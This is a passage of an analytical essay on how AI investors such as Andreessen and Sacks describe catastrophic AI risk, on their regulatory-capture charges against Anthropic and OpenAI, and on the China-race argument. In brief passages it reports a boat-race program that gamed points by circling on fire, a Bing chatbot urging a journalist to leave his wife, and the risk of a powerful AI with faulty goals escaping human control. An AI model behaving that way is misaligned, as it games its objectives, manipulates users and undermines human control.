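At the end of May 2025 Sacks, by then the President's adviser on AI, discussed fears of AI on the All-In Podcast episode *AI Doom vs Boom, EA Cult Returns, BBB Upside, US Steel*. Amodei had just warned of heavy job losses among office workers. Sacks accepted that people could reasonably worry about a superintelligence growing beyond human control or about widespread unemployment. But he said others were hyping these worries "to a level that there's simply no evidence for".

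That remark is often quoted as his view of the risk, but it contains no estimate. About twelve minutes later he said that there was "some nonzero risk of AI growing into a superintelligence that's beyond our control", that it was very hard to put a percentage on it, and that he thought about it all the time. He added that the risk of China winning the AI race might be "like, 30%", whereas existential risk was "probably a much lower percentage".

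This counts as a loose risk estimate because Sacks compared the danger with something he had given a number. It puts his p(doom) well below 30%. For most speakers, "much lower" could mean 10%, 1% or 0.01%, so his words are consistent with the 5% or 10% that the median AI researcher gave in the surveys. They don't show that he disagreed with those researchers about how likely a catastrophe is. He may have, but the disagreement he described in the episode was over how loudly to warn people and how much power to give governments.

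The ceiling itself isn't very reliable, because there are no past AI races from which to estimate China's chance of winning. Sacks didn't say what period his 30% covered. Later in the episode he measured winning by market share, and said it would mean big trouble if Chinese technology had 80% of the world market. Losing a market and losing control of a superintelligence are such different events that comparing them is little help in understanding either.

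Still, the word "nonzero" separates Sacks from Andreessen's profile, because someone who starts at 1% or even 0.01% can revise that estimate in light of later events. By that August he was writing that AI models were "still at zero in terms of setting their own objective function", according to Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025). He was describing what the systems of 2025 could do, not giving a new estimate of the risk.

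Sacks had a reason for not being more exact. He complained that the forecast he attributed to Amodei, that half of white-collar jobs would go within two years, had "a level of specificity" that nobody could justify. The complaint is reasonable, and it would have applied to Sacks too if he had put existential risk at 3.7%. But a few minutes after making it, he gave a rough figure for China without claiming it was precise. He could have done the same for existential risk, perhaps by saying it was below 5%, and listeners would have understood him much better.

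Sacks's standard of evidence is also open to question. He said the greatest danger was a government using AI to control everyone, and that this was the only danger the hosts had discussed for which he had seen "tangible evidence". He cited Google's image generator, which in early 2024 had drawn a black George Washington, and President Biden's executive order on AI, which he believed would have pushed companies to build left-wing values into their models.

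Sacks treats an image generator that rewrites history as a small failure that points to a much larger one to come. People who worry about losing control of AI reason the same way from small failures, such as the Bing chatbot that urged a journalist to leave his wife. Sacks could answer that he also pointed to a government order that he thought would turn the small failure into a large one. That would be a real difference if he had read the order correctly, but it would show only that he found the other side's evidence weaker, not that there was "no evidence".

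He also argued that none of Biden's rules would have prevented the worst outcomes, and said he would be "all ears" when somebody worked out how to prevent them. This argument is about remedies, and it could be right whether the risk is 20% or one in a million. But it sets a high bar, since safety measures such as seat belts are widely considered worth having even though they don't prevent every death.

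### What his co-hosts said

Chamath Palihapitiya, a former Facebook executive who runs the investment firm Social Capital, asked in the same episode whether people should fear government overregulation or "fear autocomplete". He conceded that the autocomplete might one day become a general intelligence, but said nobody needed to be so afraid of it "right now". This suggests a low estimate of the risk, but only for the systems of May 2025. Hinton or Hubinger could have agreed with it, since their warnings are about systems that don't yet exist.

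Palihapitiya also said that Anthropic's safety warnings tend to come at key moments in its fund-raising. Anthropic announced large new investments in May, September and October 2023, in March and November 2024, and in March 2025. With a round roughly every four or five months, a warning on a random date would usually fall within two or three months of one, so the pattern would appear even if nobody had planned it. When the hosts returned to the point, Sacks, unlike some of his allies, accepted that Anthropic's people were sincere. He said he thought they believed in the danger all the time, and that perhaps only the press releases were timed for the fund-raising.

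Jason Calacanis, an early investor in Uber, told the audience that the worriers feared, "as science fiction as it is", that a superintelligence would kill humanity, and that they had turned a nonzero chance into almost a certainty. His science fiction remark comes close to denying the risk outright, but he was describing other people's opinions and didn't give his own estimate.

David Friedberg, who founded the agricultural data company Climate Corporation, spoke mostly about jobs and prices. Of the warnings in general, he said that a big social change leaves a vacuum, and that "fear is a great way of getting into power". This may explain why some people repeat the warnings, but like Andreessen's comparison with a cult, it doesn't help to estimate the risk.

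### Casado and the Senate forum

Martin Casado had the best opportunity of anyone at a16z to state a probability of catastrophe. On 6 December 2023, Schumer held one of his closed-door "AI Insight Forums" on extinction and other long-term risks. Axios (2023) named Casado among the featured participants, along with Malo Bourgon, who runs Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The U.S. Senate's *Statements From The Eighth Bipartisan Senate Forum On Artificial Intelligence* lists statements from both men and from Bengio, so Casado almost certainly took part.

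*Senator Schumer Opening Statement* (Schumer, 2023) outlines a morning with an hour on the risks and then an hour on possible solutions. Schumer reportedly asked each guest for a p(doom). No answer from Casado has come to light, but reporters weren't in the room, so this is only weak evidence that he didn't give one.

In *Written Statement of Martin Casado*, under the heading "The Threat of AI Doomerism", Casado (2023) complained of a "loud chorus" of people who say that AI will end humanity but offer "minimal or no data" to support the claim. He warned that they might be overestimating what AI can do, and that a panic could lead to misguided rules and hold back useful applications.

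Casado is right that the data are thin. No one has observed a superintelligence, and the surveys measure what researchers believe rather than the danger itself. But a lack of data makes an estimate uncertain, not low. A doctor wouldn't conclude that an untested drug is safe, though she might reasonably count it as some evidence if most new drugs of its kind turn out harmless. Casado could similarly argue that people have long feared new technologies and then learned to manage them. That would give him a reason to think the risk is low, and he could then have said roughly how low.

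Schumer told reporters that the panellists had been calmer than many of the experts who speak in public about the risk to civilisation, according to the Washington Examiner's *‘Doomsday’ artificial intelligence*. In *Senator Schumer Closing Statement* (2023), he said he thought everyone could agree that AI, "if left unchecked", posed immediate and long-term risks. He also said that open-source competition could help make AI safer under certain conditions. Casado would presumably have welcomed the point about open source, but it is harder to say whether he agreed about the risks, because Schumer was speaking for a room full of people who disagreed with each other.

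### The statements side by side

The table sorts these remarks into the four kinds of statement set out at the start. A person can appear more than once, because people often say different things at different times.

| Name | Role at the time | Date | Words | Kind of statement | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marc Andreessen | Co-founder, a16z | June 2023 | "category error" | Flat denial | His essay *Why AI Will Save the World* |
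| Marc Andreessen | Co-founder, a16z | 2023 | "p(Doom) = 0" | Number | *The New Yorker*, March 2024 |
| Martin Casado | General partner, a16z | December 2023 | "minimal or no data to substantiate their claims" | Argument about something else (evidence) | Casado |
| David Sacks | White House adviser on AI | May 2025 | "hyped up to a level that there's simply no evidence for" | Argument about something else (evidence) | All-In Podcast |
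| David Sacks | White House adviser on AI | May 2025 | "probably a much lower percentage" (than 30%) | Comparison | All-In Podcast |
| Chamath Palihapitiya | Head of Social Capital | May 2025 | "you should not be so afraid of the autocomplete right now" | Argument about something else (current systems) | All-In Podcast |
| Jason Calacanis | Start-up investor | May 2025 | "as science fiction as it is" | Close to a flat denial | All-In Podcast |
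| David Friedberg | Entrepreneur and investor | May 2025 | "fear is a great way of getting into power" | Argument about something else (motives) | All-In Podcast |

Sacks has since left his post, and Fortune (2026) was calling him the administration's former AI czar by June 2026.

The table includes only what Palihapitiya, Calacanis and Friedberg said in one episode, though each of them has talked about AI in many others. The search behind the table did not cover Horowitz, Gurley or Krishnan, or three other people who often come up in this debate: Garry Tan, who runs the start-up programme Y Combinator; Peter Thiel, who co-founded PayPal; and Vice President JD Vance, who was a venture investor before he entered politics. Any of them may have given a figure.

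Within these limits, the table has one number and one comparison, and they contradict each other if Andreessen meant his zero literally. It would be unfair to make too much of how few estimates there are, since most people who talk about AI, including many who fear it, never state a probability. The entries from Casado and Sacks are more telling, because both men discussed extinction at some length and complained about other people's exaggerations. A critic needs at least a rough idea of a risk's true size to show that someone has exaggerated it.

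### "Beyond P(doom)"

On 25 June 2026 Navin Girishankar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a research institute in Washington, interviewed Andreessen for *Beyond P(doom)* (2026). "P(doom)" is shorthand for the probability of an AI catastrophe. CSIS's announcement said that the two men would "press past the settled question of whether AI is going to transform our world" and then discuss who bears the cost, whether institutions can absorb the disruption, and how to make sure that "the losses are survivable".

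The announcement calls it settled that AI will transform the world, though its title alone might suggest that the settled question is p(doom). Andreessen and Hinton both expect the transformation but disagree about whether people will survive it. The announcement uses "survivable" to describe losses from economic and social disruption, such as the loss of a job.

*Beyond P(doom)* (Andreessen and Girishankar, 2026), the summary that a16z published four days later, covers productivity, export controls, data centres, energy and competition with China. Andreessen argued that regulation, policy choices and a shortage of infrastructure now hold progress back more than technology does. Neither the announcement nor the summary mentions extinction. Andreessen may have discussed it during the hour-long conversation, but no evidence has turned up that he repeated or withdrew his estimate of zero.

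He was speaking as one of the President's advisers on science and technology, so the omission from both descriptions is more interesting than it would have been in 2023. But someone who thinks the risk is negligible has no reason to bring it up, and would naturally want to spend the hour on energy and jobs.

### Investors who worried more

Several people with large financial stakes in AI have emphasized the risk of catastrophe. This suggests that financial interest, which critics often use to explain Andreessen's and Sacks's views, is not the whole explanation.

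Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped build Skype, invested early in DeepMind, the London laboratory that Google later bought, and led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021. He also co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which asked for a six-month pause in its open letter of March 2023, and he signed the letter. A month later Ian Hogarth, a British investor with stakes in dozens of AI start-ups, including Anthropic, urged companies in a *Financial Times* essay to slow down what he called the race to God-like AI. That June the British government put him in charge of the task force that became its AI Safety Institute.

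Elon Musk has put the risk at anything from about 10% to 30%, and he owns much more of an AI company than Andreessen does. He founded xAI in March 2023, the same month he too signed the letter asking for a pause. When xAI announced a $6 billion funding round in May 2024, it named a16z among the investors. Musk and Andreessen therefore both had money in xAI, but Musk had put the risk at 10% or more and Andreessen had put it at zero. Their estimates can't differ just because one of them had a financial interest in AI and the other didn't.

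Reid Hoffman, who co-founded LinkedIn, holds a position between the two. In Newcomer's *Two Titans on the Future of AI*, a podcast interview from late 2023, he called himself "a 95%-98% supporter" of Biden's executive order. The percentage describes how much of the order he supported and isn't an estimate of risk. He liked its provisions on reporting and on red teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave before its public release. He disliked the order's idea that the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition law, should watch the AI industry for anti-competitive conduct. He didn't believe that the big companies were holding start-ups back. Hoffman sat on Microsoft's board and said he had been the "first money in" on OpenAI through his foundation.

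Vinod Khosla also took part in Newcomer's podcast, but his p(doom) is harder to determine. His quarrel with Andreessen over open models doesn't reveal it, because someone who doesn't think extinction at all likely can still oppose publishing models for fear that China will copy them.

These cases show that a stake in AI doesn't determine what an investor says about the danger, though it may still influence it. Suppose 40 of 100 investors would voice serious concern if they had no money in AI, and owning shares cuts that number to 20. The effect would be large, but a journalist could still find 20 worried shareholders to interview. Tallinn, Hogarth, Musk and Hoffman are also a poor sample of investors in general, because they are famous partly for being unusual.

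An investor's beliefs about AI can also lead to his investments. Tallinn was worried about AI before he put money into Anthropic, and has described his investments as partly a way of giving safety-minded people a say in the industry. Something similar may be true of Andreessen, whose optimism about technology is much older than his firm's AI holdings. He invests in new technology because he believes in it, and a critic who sees only the shares could easily conclude that they caused the optimism.

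A cynic can attribute any view of AI risk to self-interest. When Musk asked for a pause, some people said he wanted time for his own company to catch up. When Anthropic warns of danger, Palihapitiya sees a pitch to investors. When Andreessen denies the danger, his critics say he is protecting his portfolio. Each of these explanations could be true, but if self-interest can explain a stated probability of zero, 30% or anything in between, we can't use it to predict what a particular investor will say.

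Financial interest is a somewhat better explanation of which rules people want. Hoffman supported most of Biden's order but objected to the part about competition, which could have hurt Microsoft and OpenAI. Andreessen, whose firm owned shares in many start-ups and in the open-model developer Mistral, objected most strongly to licensing and limits on open models. Both men's preferences fit their holdings fairly well, though each may also have been sincere.

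To measure how much investors' holdings affect their beliefs, someone would have to ask many of them the same precisely worded question about extinction and compare their answers with what they own. Anonymity would help, because an investor who thinks the risk is 10% may not want to say so to the companies he funds.

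## How did regulatory capture become the central argument?

The investors seldom said how likely a catastrophe was, but they often discussed who would profit from laws to prevent one. They accused the leading AI companies of exaggerating the danger, or at least using it, to obtain rules that would hurt smaller competitors. Andreessen gave this argument a few paragraphs in his June 2023 essay. By October 2025 Sacks was making it from the White House against a named company, and he was still making it in August 2026.

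### Why a company might want regulation

George Stigler, an economist at the University of Chicago, argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that companies routinely ask for rules that bind them. He wrote that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and works mainly for its benefit. He argued that a powerful industry prefers a limit on entry to a subsidy, because a subsidy attracts newcomers, who share it until little is left for anyone, while a limit on entry keeps them out. He noted that the federal board in charge of airlines had not let a single new trunk airline start since 1938. Voters rarely stop such rules, because they can't vote on each one separately and have little reason to study it.

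Stigler's best example is truck weight limits. In the early 1930s, Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served one railway station, but only 7,000 pounds if it served two or more and could therefore compete with the trains. Stigler also compared limits across the states and found them looser where farmers owned many trucks, where the railways specialised in long hauls that trucks couldn't yet match, and where the roads were good. Heavy trucks break up weak roads, so even in Stigler's own data, the limits seem to have reflected a real public problem as well as the wishes of the railways.

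Carrigan and Coglianese point out in their chapter on Stigler's "The Theory of Economic Regulation" that the article never uses the phrase "regulatory capture", though people now treat it as the source of the idea. Later economists have softened his rule. An essay in ProMarket, the magazine of a Chicago research centre named after Stigler, says that he "overclaims". Sam Peltzman, another Chicago economist, argues that a rule can make people safer and still favour big companies, according to Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022). His examples are American drug approval, which large firms can afford far more easily than small ones, and the Dodd-Frank banking law of 2010, whose costs drove out many smaller banks.

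In *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), Bruce Yandle recalled that when he began reviewing costly federal rules as a government economist in 1976, he expected the regulated industries to be on his side. Instead, some of their representatives feared that he would succeed in getting rid of the rules. He concluded that businesses often want protection from competition, and that they get it most easily when somebody else supplies a respectable reason. His example of such a reason was alcohol, which he called a problem, and his theory doesn't imply that the Baptists were wrong about it.

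To see how the protection works, suppose a law makes every AI developer, whatever its size, spend $1 million a year on safety reports and an outside auditor.

| | Ten-person start-up | Large laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly spending | $3 million | $5 billion |
| Cost of complying | $1 million | $1 million |
| Cost as a share of spending | 33% | 0.02% |
| Share if the law exempts companies with revenue below $500 million | 0% | 0.02% |

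Without an exemption, the start-up has to raise a third more money or let about three of its ten people go. The $1 million cost would barely affect the laboratory, which could easily come out ahead. If it keeps half of every extra dollar of sales as profit, it recovers the cost by gaining $2 million of business from start-ups that give up. With an exemption, only the laboratory pays until the start-up reaches $500 million in revenue. The $1 million is then 0.2% of the start-up's revenue and unlikely to stop it growing.

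So whether a rule entrenches big companies depends on how legislators write it. The investors often spoke as though all regulation had the effect shown in the third row of the table.

### Altman's licence

Andreessen was using the argument long before he was asked about extinction. In December 2014 he called Utah's attempt to ban Zenefits a "classic example of regulatory capture", in a tweet that his firm, a16z, reproduced in *How ‘Regulatory Capture’ Benefits Incumbents… and Hurts Consumers* (2014). Zenefits, in which a16z had invested, gave employers free personnel software and earned commissions on the insurance they bought through it, which annoyed traditional brokers. Utah changed its law in the company's favour the next year. In 2016 the head of Zenefits resigned after it emerged that employees had sold insurance without the necessary licences. Andreessen was probably right about Utah's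 rule, but the licensing rule that Zenefits broke had a sensible purpose.

The investors' suspicion of regulatory capture had a solid basis from the start. On 16 May 2023 Altman told a Senate subcommittee that the government might require licences and tests for models above a certain level of capability (Hendrix 2023). When Senator Lindsey Graham proposed an agency to oversee the companies, Altman said OpenAI would be "enthusiastic about that" and agreed that the agency should be able to take a licence away. According to PBS's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman testifies before Senate Judiciary Committee* (2023), he had either an American or a global agency in mind. Nine days later Microsoft, OpenAI's biggest investor, published a plan to license data centres as well as models. In September two members of the subcommittee, Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, put a licensing body at the centre of their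 proposed AI law.

A licence to build is the kind of control over entry that Stigler described, and the market leader was asking for it two months after releasing GPT-4. Altman's answer was that oversight should concentrate on the few companies able to train the largest models, including his own, as reported in GeekWire's *OpenAI's Sam Altman calls for incredible scrutiny of major AI tech companies* (2023). A threshold would have spared most start-ups, but any that hoped to catch up with OpenAI would have had to cross it and get a permit from an agency that OpenAI had helped to design. These proposals are the investors' best evidence of regulatory capture, and using them doesn't require guessing what Altman privately wanted.

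Three weeks after the hearing, Andreessen applied Yandle's labels to AI. He said the bootleggers were chief executives who would make more money if the government protected them from start-ups and open source, and warned that in such alliances the bootleggers win. His example was Dodd-Frank, which politicians had promoted as a fix for banks that were too big to fail but which left those banks bigger. According to Fortune (2023), he repeated his warning of a cartel on a podcast in July and said that nobody would be able to compete without "fleets of lawyers".

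Peltzman's view of Dodd-Frank supports part of this, but the number of American banks had already fallen by more than half between the mid-1980s and 2010, so the law can't be the whole explanation. The country also wouldn't necessarily have been better off without the law, because the lost competition has to be weighed against any banking crises the law has prevented.

Sacks expected the licensing campaign to succeed. After Altman began calling for an AI equivalent of the Atomic Energy Commission, Sacks predicted on All-In that the software industry would tire of conflicting demands and end up with a "federal software commission". All-In Predictions (2025), a website that checks the hosts' forecasts, found no such body as of the end of November 2025.

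Altman also did not keep asking for strict regulation. TIME reported that by June 2023 OpenAI had already lobbied the European Union to weaken parts of its AI Act. Fortune (2025) reported that in May 2025 he told the Senate the country needed "sensible regulation" that "does not slow us down". This counts against the theory that he wanted regulation as a barrier to competitors, since OpenAI had far more serious competitors in 2025 than in 2023 and so more reason to want one. An investor could reply that Altman adjusts his public position to his audience, and did so after the 2024 election. If so, neither his alarm in 2023 nor his calm in 2025 is good evidence of how dangerous AI is.

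### Gurley's talk and the Little Tech Agenda

Bill Gurley made the capture argument most fully in a talk at the All-In Summit in September 2023. He called it "2,851 Miles", after the distance between Silicon Valley and Washington, and suggested that this distance explained much of the Valley's success. He quoted Stigler and told stories from his own career and the pandemic. In one, Philadelphia planned a citywide wireless network, and the telephone company Verizon lobbied for a state law that made such networks much harder for cities to offer. Gurley's firm had backed a company that made the equipment. In another, Americans paid far more than Germans for home Covid tests because American regulators had approved so few of them. He ended with AI. He thought the leading companies were inviting regulation unusually early, and that the threat they had in mind was open source.

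They are good stories, and the one about Covid tests shows that too much caution can itself cause deaths. But Gurley chose cases in which regulation had gone wrong, so they can't show how often it does. A talk about aviation safety or lead in petrol would have left a different impression. He was also discussing goods whose failures do limited harm, such as routers, which customers can replace.

In July 2024 Andreessen and Horowitz turned the argument into a political programme, *The Little Tech Agenda*. They wrote that bad government policies had become "the #1 threat" to start-ups, and promised to support politicians who favoured start-ups and oppose those who didn't, whatever their party. AI was only one of the agenda's concerns, alongside cryptocurrency and taxes on investment gains. The name "Little Tech" suggests small start-ups, but the firm speaking for them managed more than $40 billion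 and one of its founders sat on Meta's board.

That raises the question of whether the interests of little and big technology companies really conflict over AI safety rules, although the firm may still be right about start-ups, which do need someone to speak for them. Four months later Andreessen and Horowitz published a joint statement on AI policy with Satya Nadella and Brad Smith, the two most senior people at Microsoft. The four agreed that governments should regulate AI only where the benefits outweigh the costs, and should concentrate on misuse. Microsoft had asked for licences only 18 months before, so if licensing was a scheme by the big companies against the small, one of the main companies behind it soon gave it up.

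### The meetings with Biden's officials

Andreessen gave his most dramatic evidence in a December 2024 interview with the journalist Bari Weiss. He said that he and Horowitz had met Biden administration officials in Washington that May and had come away horrified. By his account, the officials told them that two or three large companies would run AI under close government control, and advised them not to fund AI start-ups because the government would not allow such companies to exist. When he objected that the mathematics was already public, he said, they answered that the government had classified whole areas of physics during the Cold War and could do the same again. He and Horowitz decided after the meetings to endorse Trump.

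Former Biden officials have disputed this account. Nobody has published a recording or minutes of the meetings, so outsiders can only compare the account with what the administration did. Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers of the largest models to report on their work but not to get a licence, and it told agencies to promote competition in AI. In July 2024, two months after the meetings, the Commerce Department advised against restricting open-weight models. Neither decision fits a settled plan to hand AI to three companies. An official may still have speculated about where the technology was heading, or said something foolish, and Andreessen may have heard it as a threat.

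If the account is accurate, it is very serious and would explain much of the investors' later hostility to regulation. It would also differ from Stigler's theory, in which companies get the government to serve their interests, because here officials would have been choosing the winners for reasons of their own, such as national security.

### Sacks against Anthropic

On 13 October 2025, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, published the speech that started the next dispute. Clark (2025), in *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear*, compared humanity to a child who sees shapes in a dark bedroom. When the child turns on the light, the shapes are a pile of clothes on a chair, but when people look closely at AI, he said, they find "a real and mysterious creature". He said he was optimistic about the technology but also "deeply afraid". His main example was a program he and Amodei had written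 about in 2016, which was supposed to win a boat race but learned to drive in circles, on fire, hitting the same targets for points. He thought language models trained to be helpful had the same underlying problem.

Sacks replied on X the next day that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and was "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem" (quoted in Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). According to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*, Clark found the attack "perplexing" and said Anthropic agreed with the administration on many things.

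Sacks could fairly have quoted one passage in the speech, where Clark said that "a public crisis gives policymakers air cover for more ambitious things", and that his side's best hope was to tell far more people what it was worried about. A company that planned to frighten the public into supporting new laws might say something similar. But Clark didn't ask for a licence or for any limit on who may build AI. He wanted the public to force companies like his to publish data on jobs, children's safety and misaligned systems. Sacks also didn't say what was wrong with the boat example.

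Amodei (2025) answered a week later in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership*, pointing to SB 53, the California law that Anthropic had supported. The law requires the largest developers to publish their safety procedures. He said it exempted companies with yearly revenue below $500 million, and that Anthropic had proposed an early version of this exemption. He added that tens of thousands of start-ups were Anthropic's customers, so harming them made no sense. He slightly overstated the exemption, because smaller companies that train a model above the law's computing threshold still have lighter duties. Very few start-ups train models that large, though, and the ten-person company in the table above would pay nothing.

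Sacks's charge also doesn't explain how the other large companies behaved. Nolan (2025) reported in *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration* that Anthropic was the only major AI laboratory to back SB 53. In 2024 Google, Meta and OpenAI all opposed SB 1047, an earlier and stricter California bill. If these laws protected big developers from small ones, the biggest developers should have supported them most strongly.

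Sacks had accused Anthropic of damaging start-ups, but a more careful version of the charge would be that it wanted to hurt large rivals, on the scale of Meta or xAI. Anthropic said in its endorsement of SB 53 that the law would formalise what it and many other frontier companies already did. A company that already publishes its safety procedures gains a little when the law makes a less careful competitor do the same, and that may have been part of the appeal.

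His complaint about the number of state laws was stronger. A start-up may be able to afford one set of reports but not fifty different ones, and Amodei himself said he would prefer a single national standard. But the word "principally" overstates Anthropic's role. State legislators introduced more than 1,000 AI bills in 2025, many of them about fake images, hiring or chatbots for children. The Senate voted 99 to 1 against a proposal to stop states from regulating AI for ten years. Anthropic had opposed the proposal too, but no company of its size could have secured 99 votes on its own.

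Others soon joined the argument. Krishnan, then also at the White House, complained of an "AI safety industrial complex" that was using California to make law for the whole country. Hoffman called Anthropic "one of the good guys" and said that his venture firm, Greylock, had invested in it. In November Sacks wrote of a "Doomer Industrial Complex", widening the accusation from one company to the organisations that spread warnings of catastrophe, or in Yandle's terms, to the Baptists as well as the bootleggers.

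This wider charge has some merit, because some people who warn about AI could also profit from regulation. Tallinn, for example, has given heavily to groups that study extinction risk, and his Anthropic shares could gain value from rules that favor the company. But he was funding that research years before Anthropic existed. The charge applies much less to Hinton, who left Google so he could speak freely.

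### A "DMV for AI"

In August 2026 the investor Gavin Baker said on the *All-In* podcast that people he trusted had heard Amodei predict that Anthropic might one day be the only private company in the world. Anthropic called this nonsense, and Baker's claim deserves little weight because it is secondhand. Sacks repeated on the same podcast that Anthropic's strategy was regulatory capture. *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’* (Kahn, 2026) describes what followed.

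Amodei wrote that Anthropic tried hard to propose rules that slowed frontier companies down and gave smaller ones an advantage, and that many of the rules it favoured exempted companies below a certain revenue or training budget. He conceded that AI tends to concentrate economic power anyway, because training and running the best models takes a lot of computing power. Sacks answered that a regulatory agency would be "a DMV for AI", a reference to the Department of Motor Vehicles, the US state office that issues driving licences and is notorious for its queues. He expected models to wait in line for testing and approval while China went ahead. Sacks wrote that he and his allies thought frontier AI was "too powerful to centralize", whereas Amodei thought it was too powerful to distribute.

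Delay does harm companies, especially a start-up with six months of money left. But the DMV is an odd example of regulatory capture, because it licenses nearly everyone who passes a test, and nobody thinks existing drivers run it to keep new ones off the road.

Kahn replied that San Francisco regulates restaurants closely and still has more than 3,000 of them. Big chains probably find the rules easier to follow, he wrote, but the public is better off with food inspections than without them. Restaurants are a somewhat favorable example for regulation, since a kitchen inspection costs little compared with rent. Strict tests of frontier models might be closer to certifying a new airliner, and very few companies make airliners. But that is mostly because airliners cost so much to design and build, and few passengers would give up certification to have more manufacturers to choose from.

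Sacks made a better comparison a few days later. Benzinga's *David Sacks Calls AI Regulation a 'Trojan Horse'* (2026) reports that he called voluntary industry standards a "Trojan horse of a FINRA for AI" and warned that they would become compulsory and harm open models. FINRA is a private, member-funded body that regulates American stockbrokers, and most firms that sell securities to the public have to join. Large companies could easily dominate a similar body for AI, especially if they wrote its first tests around their own products. FINRA's membership fell from about 5,000 firms in 2007 to about 3,300 in 2023. Mergers and cheap online trading explain some of the fall, but small brokers have long complained about the cost of FINRA's rules.

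The Trump administration faced a similar accusation that summer. In June, Sacks praised a new executive order on frontier models and stressed that it expressly ruled out a new licensing system and so could not become an "FDA for AI", according to NewsBusters' *Sacks Sets Record Straight* (2026). In August, *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, argued that a new framework for frontier developers was voluntary "in name only". The administration had reportedly completed the framework without publishing it. That should also concern anyone who fears capture, because start-ups can't easily object to terms they haven't seen.

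### Is an agreement to slow down a cartel?

On 12 September 2026, Amodei published the essay "We Must Pace the Frontier". He proposed that AI companies coordinate how fast they advance and let outside evaluators work inside them, and that governments cooperate internationally. Altman publicly agreed. Opponents called the proposal a cartel, and the quarrel continued into October.

The word "cartel" fits this proposal much better than it fitted SB 53. Competitors who agree to produce less than they could are a cartel in the ordinary sense, whatever their reasons, and American competition law may well forbid such an agreement unless Congress permits it. Customers could also lose, because two laboratories that agree to release their next models a year late can keep charging high prices for the old ones.

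The proposal would let smaller companies catch up with the leaders, whereas an ordinary cartel has to keep outsiders from undercutting it. If the leading laboratory were 12 months ahead of a start-up and worked at half speed for a year, a start-up that carried on as before would close six months of the gap. Investors in start-ups should welcome that, unless they expect the leaders to demand that everyone else slow down too. They have some reason to expect this, because a pause that binds only the leaders won't keep the world safe for long. Outside evaluators are less of a problem because a company can admit them without making an agreement with its competitors, and Anthropic committed to admitting them.

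The obvious way to avoid a private cartel is to have a public agency set the pace of AI development and answer to Congress. Sacks had already rejected such an agency as another DMV, and voluntary standards as FINRA in disguise. Each objection has merit, but together they rule out almost any way of slowing frontier AI down, however great the danger.

### When the danger is real

Suppose a company that makes fire doors lobbies for a stricter building code. It will profit from the code and may well exaggerate how often buildings burn down, but fires do happen. A city council that discovers the lobbying should get its figures from the fire brigade instead, but it would be foolish to conclude that its buildings are safe.

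In the same way, legislators can set aside what Altman and Amodei say about the danger and look instead at evidence from people with no financial stake in AI and at experiments that other researchers can repeat. If that evidence points to a serious risk, the possibility of capture gives them a reason to write the law carefully, for example with exemptions for small companies and inspectors whom the industry doesn't pay.

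Exemptions also carry a risk that neither Sacks nor Amodei dwelt on, because a small company can build a dangerous model. Safe Superintelligence, a laboratory that a16z helped to fund, reached a valuation of $32 billion in 2025 without a product on sale. A law with only a revenue threshold would exempt such a company, even if it built the most dangerous model in the world. Using computing power or capability as the threshold would bring it under the law, along with the ambitious start-ups that the investors most want to protect. The more likely a dangerous model is, the more competition it is worth giving up to close that gap.

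## What does the China argument claim, and does it replace a judgment of the risk?

The investors could still object to a safety law that exempted every start-up in the country, on the grounds that China might not pass one like it. Andreessen closed his June 2023 essay with this argument, and Sacks was still making a version of it more than three years later.

### The argument in four steps

1. AI will give decisive economic and military power to the country that leads in it.
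2. China will build it whatever the United States does.
3. An American slowdown would therefore hand China the lead.
4. A world led by Chinese AI would be worse than the risks of moving fast.

Andreessen wrote that China's leaders see AI as a tool for "authoritarian population control, full stop", and that they intend to spread it through 5G networks, Belt and Road loans and apps like TikTok. He proposed copying Ronald Reagan's strategy against the Soviet Union, "We win, they lose", until Western AI dominated the world, "including ultimately inside China itself". The fear has a basis, because the Chinese state already uses AI to watch its citizens, most harshly in Xinjiang.

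Marc Andreessen soon noticed how well the China argument worked. In July 2023 he told the podcaster Joe Rogan that he could have two different conversations about AI with the same person in Washington (Mollman, 2023, *Marc Andreessen says his A.I. policy conversations in D.C. 'go very differently'*). By his account, the government wanted to damage the technology companies until China came up, and then it needed them to win.

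Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* reports that Mark Zuckerberg had already made the China argument in 2018. After the Cambridge Analytica privacy scandal, he told the Senate that restricting American work on things like facial recognition would let Chinese companies pull ahead. This history is a reason to check the argument carefully, but China can be a real rival even if companies also use it as a convenient excuse.

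In 2024 Trump told Horowitz and Andreessen that AI was "very scary, but we absolutely have to win", because otherwise China would, and the two men agreed, according to The New York Review of Books. Trump acknowledged the danger and decided that winning mattered more, without saying how large he thought the danger was.

### Can a harmless tool decide the future?

The first step fits badly with some of what Andreessen says elsewhere in the essay. He begins by calling AI "a computer program like any other". Later he expects it to become "the control layer for everything in the world", and says the rules for it may matter more than anything ever has. The next month he discussed on a podcast whether AI would bring a paradise without labour or an authoritarian nightmare, as Fortune (2023) reported. Beating China to an ordinary program would not justify much risk, so the race matters only if AI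 is very powerful.

Andreessen can fairly reply that people using AI to gain power is different from AI acting on its own. A hydrogen bomb has no wishes, but it would have been a disaster if Stalin alone had owned one. Andreessen can consistently believe that AI will never turn on its owners and that its owners could use it to dominate everyone else.

Someone can believe that AI could decide a war and still think it won't cause extinction, but the first belief makes the second harder to defend. An AI that could decide a war would have to be very good at planning, hacking and research. Commanders would also be tempted to let it act with little supervision, since waiting for human approval could lose the war. A fault in the system's goals would do the most damage under those conditions. Anyone who expects AI to be this powerful can't argue that it will be too weak to cause extinction. They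 have to rely on the claim that people will stay in control, which Hinton and others doubt.

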